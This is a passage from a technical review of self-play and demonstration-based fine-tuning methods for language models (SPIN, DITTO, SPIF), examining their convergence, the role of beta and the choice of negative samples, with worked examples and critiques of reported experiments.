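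Later tests of SPIN used different tasks. Cai and colleagues found that a SPIN-like baseline did no better than SFT on maths, but they used newer models. Li and colleagues reported that their reward-based training matched or beat SPIN on instruction following. SPIN's five-point gain may therefore depend on the model, the data or the test.

### The lemma about outdoing the demonstrator

Shaikh and colleagues give two reasons why DITTO might beat SFT. First, it trains on many more comparisons than there are demonstrations. Second, it can, in some circumstances, do better than the person it imitates, whereas SFT only copies them. They support the second claim with a lemma adapted from Brown and colleagues' work on D-REX.

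Let r be the person's true reward and 𝒟_E the set of demonstrations. Let π* be the best policy for the KL-penalised objective 𝒥_KL under that reward, and π̂ the policy that DITTO produces. The lemma states that π̂ earns a higher average reward than the demonstrations if

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[r] \;>\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

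The left side is the gap between the best achievable objective and the demonstrations' average reward. The right side is small or negative when the trained policy is closer to the best policy than to the reference model.

The proof starts from the formula that DPO uses to write the reward in terms of its best policy. Substituting that formula into the objective shows that any policy falls short of the best value by β times its divergence from π*:

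$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{\pi}) = \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

By definition, the objective is also the average reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model, so adding the penalty back gives the reward itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[r] = \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

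If we require this to exceed the demonstrations' average and rearrange, we get the lemma's condition. Every step also works in reverse, so the condition is equivalent to the conclusion, and the lemma doesn't show that DITTO will satisfy it. The proof uses nothing about how π̂ was trained, so it holds equally for a policy produced by SFT and can't explain why DITTO would do better.

For example, a prompt might have two possible replies, a good one with reward 1 and a poor one with reward 0. If the reference model writes each half the time and β is 1, the best policy writes the good reply 73% of the time, and its objective value is 0.62. If the person writes the good reply 60% of the time, their average reward is 0.60. A model that reaches the best policy satisfies the condition, since 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02 is greater than −0.11, and its average reward is 0.13 higher than the person's.

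Now suppose the person always writes the good reply. The left side becomes 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. If the model also always writes the good reply, the right side is −0.38 too, so the model ties with the person. For any other model, the right side is larger. No model can satisfy the condition, because no reply earns more than 1.

DITTO's derivation assumes the second case. Shaikh and colleagues define the expert as the policy with the highest expected reward, so no policy can beat the expert on average. DITTO ranks demonstrations above the model's replies based on this assumption, so if the model started to outdo the person, many of those rankings would be wrong.

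The lemma compares the model with the texts in the dataset, so it could still apply if those demonstrations scored below the expert's own average. But an expert who maximises expected reward writes a best possible reply to every prompt. The seven emails could then score below the expert's average only if even the best replies to their prompts score low. A model that scored higher on other prompts would have had easier tasks, and on the same prompts it could at most tie with the expert.

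The claim is more interesting without that definition. People write some emails in a hurry and don't always choose the phrasing they would prefer on reflection. Suppose someone writes better replies more often than the reference model does, but not every time. The density ratio is then higher for the better replies, and a policy that exaggerates this difference will write them more consistently than the person does. In the example, a person who writes the good reply 60% of the time would do worse than a model that writes it 90% of the time.

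The same exaggeration makes a model worse when a person's distinctive trait is a habit and not a preference. Someone who jokes in 60% of their emails might welcome a model that jokes in 90%, or might already joke as much as their readers will tolerate. The demonstrations would look the same in both cases.

Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite about their own method, SPIN. They say its fixed target, the distribution of demonstrations, limits the model's performance, and they suggest that future work let the target change during training. The game and likelihood readings both imply this limit. Only a learned reward can push the model past the demonstrations, and this helps only if the reward reflects what the person values.

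### Putting the model up against the writer

Neither paper's main experiments can show a model beating the person it learned from. The judge in DITTO's benchmark uses the author's text as the standard, so the best possible result is a close resemblance. Participants in its user study wrote emails only for the training tasks, so the models' output on the test tasks can't be compared with their own writing. SPIN's leaderboard scores don't involve the writer.

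Cho and colleagues compared generated text with the author's own text for the same prompt. DITTO won 25.0% of the time on CMCC and 10.0% on CCAT. Text that the judge couldn't distinguish from the author's would win about half the time, so on this evidence DITTO fell well short of matching the authors it was trained on.

In slightly more than half of these comparisons, the judge found the text from Claude with TICL closer in style to the five sample texts than the author's own new text was. This doesn't make Claude a better writer than the author, because the judge was asked about style. People's writing varies from one text to the next, so a model that always produces their most typical phrases can resemble the samples more closely than their own new text does.

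A test of whether the model can outdo the writer would have to measure preference. Several people would write email replies to new prompts before seeing any generated text. Some weeks later, they would compare each of their replies with one from the model, unlabelled and in random order, and choose the one they would rather send. Many would still recognise their own writing, so people who might receive such emails should judge the replies too. Asking separately which reply sounds more like the writer would show whether a winning model had improved on the writer's style or abandoned it.

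The test should include an SFT model trained on the same demonstrations, since the lemma would apply to it too. It would also need to be larger than DITTO's user study. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power takes about 200 independent comparisons, and more if each person judges many prompts.

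## Does the training converge, and to what?

SPIN stops after four rounds and DITTO after 40 updates, so we can't tell from the final models whether more training would have brought them closer to the person or moved them away again. Chen and colleagues' theory addresses this question for SPIN, but it proves less than they claim.

### What SPIN's theorems prove

One half of the first theorem states that a model that already matches the demonstrations minimises SPIN's loss, so the next round leaves it unchanged. This is because any lead the new model gives one reply over another would be wrong as often as it is right, and with a convex loss, the average loss is then never lower than if the model gave neither reply a lead.

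The other half states that, for a suitable β, a model that doesn't match the demonstrations doesn't minimise the loss. To prove it, Chen and colleagues show that the person's distribution has a lower loss than the current model when β is small enough. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, and the person writes the first reply 80% of the time while the model writes it 50% of the time. With β at 5, moving the model to 80% would raise the loss from 0.69 to 1.04, so this proof doesn't cover that case. Training would still change the model, because writing the first reply 57% of the time lowers the loss to 0.60.

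The second theorem gives the exact result of a round with the logistic loss. If the model can represent the solution and training finds it, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Each round multiplies the model's probabilities by the density ratio raised to the power 1/β, then rescales them. Replies that the model writes too rarely tend to become more likely, and those it writes too often less likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that the process "naturally converges" to the person's distribution, but the formula describes only one round, which can change the probabilities in the right direction and still overshoot. If the overshoot grows with each round, the training doesn't converge.

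### The missing condition on β

Chen and colleagues do not say when the rounds converge, but their formula implies a condition. Let ℓ be the log-odds of one reply over another, which is the log of the first reply's probability divided by the second's. The rescaling factor cancels, which leaves

$$\ell_{t+1} - \ell_E = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)(\ell_t - \ell_E).$$

An exact round therefore multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the person's by 1 − 1/β. The gap shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires β > ½. The same factor applies to every pair of replies, so the requirement is the same however many replies there are.

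In the two-reply example, the person's log-odds are log 4, or 1.39, and the model's start at zero. These are the probabilities of the first reply after each exact round:

| β | Factor on the gap | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 57% | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 91% | 68% | 86% | 75% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 94% | 50% | 94% | 50% |
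| 0.1 | −9 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

The model takes 14 rounds to get within one percentage point of the person when β is 5, but only one round when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the first round gives the second reply a probability of about one in a million, and the next round overcorrects, giving the first reply a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove part of this result in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. If β is at least 1, each exact round reduces the forward divergence KL(π_E‖π) to at most 1 − 1/β times its previous value. In the example with β = 5, one round starts with a divergence of 0.193, so the upper bound after it is 0.154, and the actual value is 0.119. The proof relies on x^(1/β) being concave, which is not true when β is below 1. It therefore does not cover values between ½ and 1, where the model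 overshoots but still converges, or the 0.1 that SPIN used for three of its four rounds.

The log-odds calculation assumes unlimited demonstrations, a model that can represent any distribution, and training rounds that each minimise the loss exactly. With only one email per prompt, a model that converged would reproduce that email word for word.

### Why SPIN can work with β at 0.1

SPIN's scores rose in every round and showed no sign of these wild swings, probably because each round ended well short of the exact minimum. If a round covers a fraction η of the distance to that minimum, measured in log-odds, it multiplies the gap between the model and the person's distribution by 1 − η/β. With β at 0.1, the gap shrinks as long as each round covers less than 20% of the distance, and a round that covered 10% would land exactly on the person's distribution.

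Chen and colleagues trained SPIN in small steps, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the first two rounds and 10⁻⁷ in the last two. Since each round starts in the same direction as SFT, a version of SPIN that replaced its opponent after every tiny update would follow that direction throughout and converge for the same reason SFT does. On this account, the stability comes from stopping each round early, before training gets far from SFT.

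Chen and colleagues also tried training for longer in the first round. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and further epochs brought modest gains without lowering the scores. If longer training had driven the model towards the extreme solution for β = 0.1, its scores should eventually have fallen. The model may stop short of that solution because the dataset pairs each demonstration with only one or two sampled replies. The model can learn to rank nearly all of these pairs correctly, at which point the σ factor that weights each update falls close to zero and the model almost stops changing.

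Li, Zhang and colleagues recorded something similar when they trained SPIN. The size of the gradient started near 10⁴ and quickly collapsed to about 10⁻⁴. They treat this as a sign of unstable optimisation, which the large initial gradients could well cause. But the DPO loss also makes the gradient collapse once the pairs are well separated. A model can stall this way without matching the demonstrations, so a vanishing gradient isn't evidence of convergence.

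The shrinking gains from round to round are also ambiguous. SPIN's average leaderboard score rose by 2.66 points in the first round but by only 0.19 in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had reached its limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth before the third round and raised β to 5 before the fourth, both of which make the model move less. Even an exact round with β at 5 closes only a fifth of the gap in log-odds. The last gain could have been small because the model had little left to learn or because these settings limited how much it could change.

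### Where a frozen reference leads

Shaikh and colleagues do not analyse convergence, although DITTO's pseudocode repeats its main loop "while not converged". Their loss nevertheless allows a similar calculation. Consider only the comparisons between demonstrations and current samples, and keep the assumptions of unlimited data and a fully flexible model. The negatives come from the latest model, but the reference never changes, so an exact round gives

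$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \ell_{t+1} = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\ell_E - \ell_t}{\beta}.$$

The training rests where a round changes nothing. Setting ℓ_{t+1} equal to ℓ_t gives

$$\ell^{*} = \frac{\beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + \ell_E}{1+\beta}, \qquad \pi^{*} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_E^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

The resting point is a compromise between the reference model and the person. With β at 0.05, the person's log-odds get about 95% of the weight. If the reference model writes the first reply 50% of the time and the person 80%, the resting point is 78.9%. DITTO's frozen reference therefore reduces accuracy only slightly at this β, even though the resting point is no longer the person's distribution.

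Exact rounds would never reach the resting point, though, because each multiplies the gap to it by −1/β, or −20. From 50%, the first round would reduce the second reply's probability to about one in a trillion, and the next would swing it even further the other way. Exact rounds converge if β is greater than 1, but the resting point is then below 67%, less than halfway from the reference to the person in log-odds.

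Partial rounds avoid this choice. A round that covers a fraction η of the distance to its exact minimum multiplies the gap by

$$1 - \eta\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right) = 1 - 21\eta,$$

so the rounds converge if each goes less than 2/21 of the way, or about 9.5%. In the example, the first round must stop before the model writes the first reply 93% of the time. Any further, and the model would be farther from the resting point than when it started.

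DITTO's low learning rate and frequent resampling probably keep its rounds short enough, but Shaikh and colleagues do not report how far the policy moves in each round. Extra updates between samplings may be harmful because the negatives become outdated as the policy moves away from them.

### Training against the average of past models

Another way to limit overshooting is to take the negatives from many rounds instead of only the latest. In fictitious play, a game theory method that George Brown described in 1951, a player responds to the average of an opponent's past moves. If the opponent suddenly changes strategy, the average changes only a little, and so does the response.

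*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to SPIN by drawing negatives equally from all previous models. It also points out that the published SPIN algorithm samples only from the latest model, while the official code draws half its negatives from the model before that. When the model is close to matching the demonstrations and β is 0.1, the code's half-and-half split makes the swings grow by a factor of about 2.2 per exact round instead of 9, but convergence still requires β to be greater than ½.

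Averaging over every round has a stronger effect when the reference is frozen. The table uses exact rounds in the earlier example, with β at 0.05 and a resting point of 78.9%:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest replies only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Replies from all rounds equally | 100% | 100% | 1% | 84% | 71% | 88% | 70% | 82% | 78% | 80% |

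When the pool contains replies from n models, the newest model contributes 1/n of them. The pool's average therefore moves 1/n of the way towards each new model, much as a partial round moves only part of the way to its minimum. Once the pool covers 11 models, including the starting one, 1/n is below 2/21 and the swings die out. The average settles sooner than the individual models do, staying within one percentage point of the resting point from the sixth round on, while the models still range from 70% to 88%.

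DITTO's replay comparisons are a weaker form of fictitious play, because most of its negatives still come from the latest round. DITTO also samples only four times, which is too few for averaging over past rounds to prevent the swings on its own, so most of the stability must come from its small updates.

Older replies also move the resting point. Suppose every older reply in the comparisons comes from the starting model, which writes the first of the two replies half the time. With small updates and β at 0.05, training settles at:

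| Comparisons | Probability of the first reply at rest |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations over current replies only | 78.9% |
| Demonstrations over current and older replies, in a ratio of 7 to 2 | 86.6% |
| DITTO's full mix, including 10% intermodel comparisons | 91.7% |

The starting model wrote the second reply more often than the person does. Its old samples still count against that reply after the policy has corrected this, which pushes the policy past the person's 80%. Intermodel comparisons favour the newer replies, so they push the policy further in the direction it has already moved. If training ran long enough for nearly all the older replies to come from settled models, the policy would settle back at about 79%. A run of four rounds could stop while the push past 80% is still strong.

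Shaikh and colleagues add replay and intermodel comparisons to limit overfitting, because the older samples spread the reduction in probability over more kinds of reply. These calculations are consistent with that purpose, but they show that DITTO's full mix has no fixed target during a short run. Where training would settle depends on how many old replies remain and how far the policy has moved since it generated them.

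### Holding the model near its starting point

Alami and colleagues also add a penalty for moving away from the model that SPIN started with, which they call the base model. SPIN's KL penalty measures change from the previous model. They give that penalty a weight of α and the new one a weight of 1 − α. Together, the two are equivalent to using a blended reference model,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{1-\alpha}.$$

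The blended reference is the same as SPIN's when α is 1 and stays frozen, as in DITTO, when α is 0. If the negatives come only from the latest model, an exact round multiplies the model's gap to its resting point by α − 1/β, so exact rounds converge when β is greater than 1/(1 + α). This threshold rises from ½ for SPIN to 1 for a frozen reference. Keeping the reference closer to the base model therefore makes exact rounds less stable, because the reference pulls the model back while the density-ratio correction stays just as strong.

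Alami and colleagues used an α of 0.95 for their reported results, and at that value the penalty has little effect on an exact round. With β at 0.1, the factor would be −9.05 instead of −9, and the resting point in the two-reply example would be 79.9% instead of 80%. With α at 0.8, it would be 79.6%. Yet they found that with α below 0.8, their models stayed too close to the base model for benchmark scores to improve much from round to round. If their β was near SPIN's, the penalty must have had its effect mainly because training in each round was unfinished. With a blended reference, a pair that earlier rounds have separated keeps part of its lead at the start of the next round, so it has less weight than in SPIN.

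They tested these changes on Gemma 2B, a much smaller model than the one Chen and colleagues used, with demonstrations from UltraChat. With the penalty in place and negatives from the latest two models, the average leaderboard score rose from 46.65 after one round to 47.60 after three. With negatives from only the latest model, the score stayed between 46.57 and 46.69, whereas exact rounds would produce growing swings.

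The evidence for the penalty comes from MT-Bench, where Alami and colleagues report that it improved on plain SPIN in the humanities and in science and technology. Adding fictitious play to plain SPIN improved writing and role-play. When they combined it with the penalty, the gains were marginal and reasoning got slightly worse. They present fictitious play as promising from the third round on, which fits the fact that earlier rounds have only one or two past models to average.

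They also noticed that the loss measures change from the blended reference even though the negatives come from other models. Sampling from the blend is difficult because multiplying two models' next-token probabilities and rescaling at each step does not give the blend's distribution over whole replies. They trained a separate sampler to approximate the blend, but performance fell from the second round on. They attribute this to the sampler's training, which they suggest needs more work.

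### Limiting the reward

Li, Zhang and colleagues locate the instability in the reward. Some demonstrations are no better than the model's replies, and SPIN's implicit reward can grow without limit as it tries to rank even those pairs correctly. Their alternative, SPIF, gives the reward fixed targets of +0.5 for demonstrations and −0.5 for the model's replies:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\!\left[\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi}{\pi_t} - \tfrac12\Big)^2\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\!\left[\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi}{\pi_t} + \tfrac12\Big)^2\right] + \tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Big(\log\tfrac{\pi}{\pi_t}\Big)^2\right].$$

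The last term is averaged over both kinds of text and penalises any change in log-probability, with a strength set by ζ. Raising a demonstration's reward past its target increases the loss, whereas in SPIN, widening the gap between a demonstration and a reply always lowers the loss on that pair.

A bounded reward can still produce a large change to the policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.001, so a reward of −0.5 corresponds to a fall of 500 in log-probability. In an exact round, the ζ term would have to limit the change. With their ζ of 0.001, each exact round closes about half the remaining gap once the model is near the person's distribution. In the two-reply example, the first round goes from 50% to about 66%. Without the ζ term, a round that started near the person's distribution would overshoot it by a factor of about 250.

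Their experiments partly fit this analysis. Performance fell when they widened the targets to +2 and −2. By the calculation, those targets are almost exactly at the edge of stability, because each round would move twice as far as it should. Performance also fell with targets of ±0.125, which would close only an eighth of the gap per round. But removing the ζ term lowered the average score on their smallest model by just 0.6 points, whereas exact rounds would have failed badly without it. As with SPIN, incomplete training probably provides much of the stability.

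Li, Zhang and colleagues compared SPIF with SPIN and with SPACE, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that builds on noise-contrastive estimation, a way of learning a distribution by distinguishing its samples from artificial ones. They trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaged five runs. These are the means of their scores on four tests of knowledge and commonsense reasoning:

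| | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.24 | 63.16 | 72.91 |
| SFT | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 |
| SPIN, one round | 64.00 | 64.19 | 72.97 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 64.43 | 64.36 | 73.44 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 |
| SPACE, three rounds | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 |
| SPIF, three rounds | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 |

SPIF scored highest on all three models, but SPIN's average was steady across rounds, falling only once, by 0.09 points. After three rounds, SPIN had only roughly matched SFT. The stabilised methods may have done better because their updates were more useful, so these scores alone don't show that they prevented a failure to converge. Wang and colleagues also proposed T-SPIN, which uses triplets of responses instead of pairs, but Li, Zhang and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

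Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove that a general self-play game converges over many rounds if the loss is linear, the size of the reward is limited and β is tied to the number of rounds. After K rounds, the bound on the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. But the guarantee covers the average of all the models, and in practice people use the last one. As the fictitious play example shows, the average can be close to equilibrium while individual models are still far from it. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that a guarantee for the last model would need stronger assumptions.

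When the researchers ran SPIF for six rounds on the smallest model, its scores levelled off after the third. They take this as confirmation that imitation has a ceiling, but benchmark scores could also level off while the model's writing was still changing in ways the tests don't measure. A more direct check would train a new discriminator after each round to distinguish the model's replies from held-out demonstrations. If the model were converging to the person's distribution, the discriminator's accuracy should fall towards 50% and stay there.

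## Which model samples should serve as negatives?

Using replies from earlier rounds as negatives reduces the oscillation between rounds, but it also changes where training converges. Whether to use them depends on the purpose of the negatives, which differs across the three readings.

If training is treated as a game between the model and a discriminator, the negatives should come from the current model, because a discriminator trained on old replies misses faults that have appeared since. Learning a reward also requires fresh replies, but it can use any other comparison that agrees with the person's taste, including rankings among the model's own samples.

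If training is a slow form of maximum likelihood, fresh negatives, sampled from the current policy, do no harm because their average effect is zero, but the effect of stale negatives, sampled from an earlier policy, doesn't average to zero. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the person's email and a generic reply, and the loss is linear. The policy wrote the email 30% of the time when it generated the negatives and now writes it 60% of the time. An SFT step would raise the email's log-odds by 0.4 times the learning rate. Fresh negatives give the same average increase, because 40% of them are generic replies. Stale negatives give an average increase of 0.7 times the learning rate, because 70% of them are generic replies, and this increase stays the same however rarely the policy now writes the generic reply. The logistic loss eventually shrinks the increase, but only once the email's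 implicit reward is much higher than the generic reply's.

### The three kinds of comparison in DITTO

DITTO uses 70% current comparisons, 20% replay comparisons and 10% intermodel comparisons, so a batch of 24 contains about 17, five and two of each, respectively. Shaikh and colleagues argue that current comparisons alone lower the probability only of what the policy writes now. A later version could then return to a phrase that an earlier round removed, so replay keeps the old replies in training as negatives.

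Even together, current and replay comparisons lower the probability of everything except the seven emails. Only intermodel comparisons have some other text as the preferred response. If each checkpoint improves on the last, which Shaikh and colleagues do not guarantee, intermodel comparisons should give the oldest replies the lowest implicit reward and newer ones a somewhat higher reward.

They tested these choices by removing them one at a time on CMCC, the collection of student emails and blog posts:

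| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| Without intermodel comparisons | 68.1% |
| Without replay comparisons | 63.6% |
| All negatives sampled at the start | 57.3% |

These win rates can't come only from contests among the versions, because they would then average 50%. So the two-point drop without intermodel comparisons is a difference between two averages, not the result of a direct contest. The drop is also smaller than the standard error of DITTO's win rate on CMCC in the main benchmark, which is 2.3 points across the ten authors.

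Comparing the versions author by author would remove some of this variation, but a two-point average gap among ten authors is significant at the 5% level only if the individual authors' gaps have a standard deviation below 2.8 points. The main benchmark's percentages are consistent with 72 or 108 judgements per author, so 2.8 points is two or three judgements, and we can't tell from this experiment whether intermodel comparisons help.

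The larger gaps are more convincing. The 6.5-point drop without replay would pass the same test if the standard deviation were at most 9.1 points, and the 12.8-point drop from sampling only at the start would pass if it were at most 17.9. DITTO's win rates in the main benchmark have a standard deviation of about 7.3 points across authors. If the standard deviation here is similar, sampling only at the start almost certainly hurts performance, and replay probably helps.

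The ablations are also slightly biased toward the full method. Shaikh and colleagues chose the 70/20/10 mix from three candidates, all of which included all three kinds of comparison, and kept the tuned settings for their later tests. A version without replay might have done better with settings tuned for it.

### Fresher samples or more of them

Sampling only at the start makes the negatives older as training proceeds and leaves no later rounds from which to build intermodel comparisons. If that version also drew ten replies per prompt, it trained on 70 different replies instead of 280.

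In another experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, using ten negatives per demonstration instead of two raised win rates by a relative 21% and made results more consistent across authors. Beyond ten, the gains levelled off while the running time kept growing.

Over four rounds, two negatives per demonstration give 56 different replies, and ten give 280. The full method reaches 70.1%, against 57.3% for sampling at the start, a relative gain of 22%, but it uses 280 different replies against perhaps 70. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first averages each author's own relative improvement. Still, the greater variety of replies could explain most of resampling's apparent benefit. Comparing 40 replies per prompt drawn at the start with ten drawn in each of four rounds would separate the effect of variety from that of resampling.

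More negatives should help under any of the readings. Under the likelihood reading, the replies have no effect on the first update on average, but any small sample of them adds noise. With ten replies per prompt, the standard deviation of that noise is 45% of what it is with two. This would also explain the more consistent results and the levelling off.

SPIN's evidence for fresh samples is ambiguous too. Training for extra epochs on the first round's replies never matched the second round's score, so Chen and colleagues concluded that repeated rounds are necessary. But the second round had new replies, twice as many pairs and a new reference model, and any of these could have produced the improvement.

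Half the negatives in that second round were left over from the first. Suppose the starting model ends 10% of its replies with a stock offer of further help, while the person and the second model each do so 1% of the time. The rate in the combined pool of negatives is 5.5%, so the best discriminator gives the phrase a score of log(0.01/0.055) = −1.7. Training therefore keeps making the phrase less likely, even though the model already uses it only as often as the person does. This helps prevent the phrase from becoming too common again, but it can also make the model use it less often than the person does.

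### Old samples in adversarial imitation

Researchers in robot control kept old samples for a related reason. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward on which a new learner could train in a changed environment. GAIL can't supply one, because its discriminator ends at 0.5 everywhere. Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a particular form,

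$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where D is now the probability that the expert took the action. When D has settled at 0.5, f still contains a usable reward.

In one test, researchers learned a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot. They then shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. This policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's policy, which was reused from the original robot without retraining.

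A policy that starts from scratch behaves clumsily at first, and a discriminator trained only on recent, skilled samples may no longer score clumsy behaviour well. Fu and colleagues therefore add policy samples from the previous 20 iterations to the discriminator's negatives. They claim that this reduces the problem somewhat. They also did this for the main rival method that learns a reward, so their comparison of the two methods doesn't measure the effect of adding older samples.

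DITTO needs this protection less, because it never trains a new policy on its implicit reward. The policy itself could still drift back to an old fault, but the DPO loss handles this well because a pair has little effect until the fault returns. Suppose training has raised the email's log-probability by 10 and lowered an old reply's by 60. With β at 0.05, the email leads by 3.5 and the σ factor is 0.03, so the pair has almost no effect. If the old reply returns to its original probability, the lead drops to 0.5 and the factor rises to 0.38.

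AIRL, and GAD with the replay pool that Ma and colleagues added, use old samples only to train the discriminator, while the policy learns from its newest samples. DITTO uses one network as both policy and discriminator, so its old samples change the policy directly. A poor choice of old samples can therefore do more damage in DITTO than in a method with two networks.

### What a single negative teaches

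The value of a negative depends on how often the model writes it and how much it differs from the demonstration. Suppose there are three possible replies to the boiler prompt: the person's email, a generic reply and some gibberish. If each reply has its own adjustable score, a DPO update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. With an amount of 0.5, the probabilities change as follows:

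| | Email | Generic reply | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.10% |
| Generic reply as negative | 40.4% | 59.4% | 0.12% |
| Gibberish as negative | 29.2% | 70.7% | 0.05% |
| No negative, email's score raised by 0.5 | 29.2% | 70.7% | 0.09% |

For the email, using the gibberish as a negative is no better than using no negative. At the start of training, pairs like this get the same σ factor as all other pairs.

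*Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a related problem in which the logarithm magnifies the effect of the rejected response and can let it dominate training. Halving a response's probability lowers its implicit reward by β log 2, whether the probability falls from 80% to 40% or from 0.1% to 0.05%. Training can thus reduce the loss by making rare responses rarer. Sampling negatives from the current model largely avoids this because rare responses seldom turn up.

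A negative can also be too close to the demonstration. In a real model, replies share parameters, so an update for one pair affects other replies. Take a model with one parameter, θ, which it adds to a reply's score for every exclamation mark. The email has one exclamation mark, a near-copy has none and an excitable reply has three. If their probabilities are 30%, 30% and 40%, the average number of exclamation marks is 1.5. The gradient of each log-probability is the reply's own number minus that average:

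$$\nabla \log \pi(\text{email}) = 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, \qquad \nabla \log \pi(\text{near-copy}) = 0 - 1.5 = -1.5.$$

SFT follows the email's gradient of −0.5, so it lowers θ and makes the email more likely. DPO with the near-copy as the negative follows the email's gradient minus the near-copy's, −0.5 − (−1.5) = +1, so it raises θ. If θ rises by 0.2, the email's probability falls from 30% to 26%, the near-copy's falls from 30% to 22% and the excitable reply's rises from 40% to 52%. The loss on the pair still improves, because the near-copy's probability falls further than the email's. With the excitable reply as the negative, the difference would be −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, so θ would fall and the email would become more likely.

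When a sample is nearly a copy of a demonstration, much of the gradient cancels. If the two texts begin with the same words, for example, those words contribute nothing to the update. The remaining gradient comes from the differences between the texts, and following it can favour a third text that has more of whatever the sample lacks. This risk grows towards the end of a successful run, because new samples come to resemble the demonstrations. Older samples usually differ more, which is another argument for replaying them as negatives.

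### How much the losing text matters

In a larger test, Pan, Cai and colleagues (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with several answers per prompt. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt.

When the best response was always the winner, using the second-best response as the loser instead of the worst lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, from 36.5% to 33.6%. Changing the winner had a larger effect. When the worst response was always the loser, using the best response as the winner instead of the second-worst raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the loser's quality has no consistent effect, although three of the five benchmark scores on UltraFeedback fell steadily as the losers got better.

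Their explanation is that the losers affect DPO's exact solution only through the ratio between the winners' and losers' distributions. This ratio matters on texts that resemble the winners. Two sets of losers that differ only in texts unlike any winner give nearly the same ratio there, so DPO learns much the same from either set.

Pan and colleagues also study DITTO's basic arrangement, with fixed winners and losers sampled from the current policy. For small β, they show that the gradient is approximately

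$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

This extends Swamy and colleagues' result from the linear loss to the logistic loss. Training with fresh negatives adds little more to SFT than a weak pull toward the reference model. The approximation replaces the σ factor with a straight line, so it also requires small leads in implicit reward. At a lead of 0.8, the line gives 0.30 and the true factor is 0.31, but at 2.9 the values are −0.23 and 0.05. The result therefore no longer applies to pairs that training has separated well.

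The experiments on UltraFeedback agree with the theory. All the trained models in this table used the best responses as the text to imitate or prefer:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, fresh losers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, fixed second-best losers | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
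| DPO, fixed worst losers | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Fresh losers improved on SFT by at most 1.8 points. The fixed worst losers beat the fresh ones on four of the five benchmarks, and did so again on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2. However, a reward model had rated the fixed losers as bad, whereas DITTO's negatives are random samples from the policy with no such rating. These results therefore don't show that old samples would be better than new ones in DITTO.

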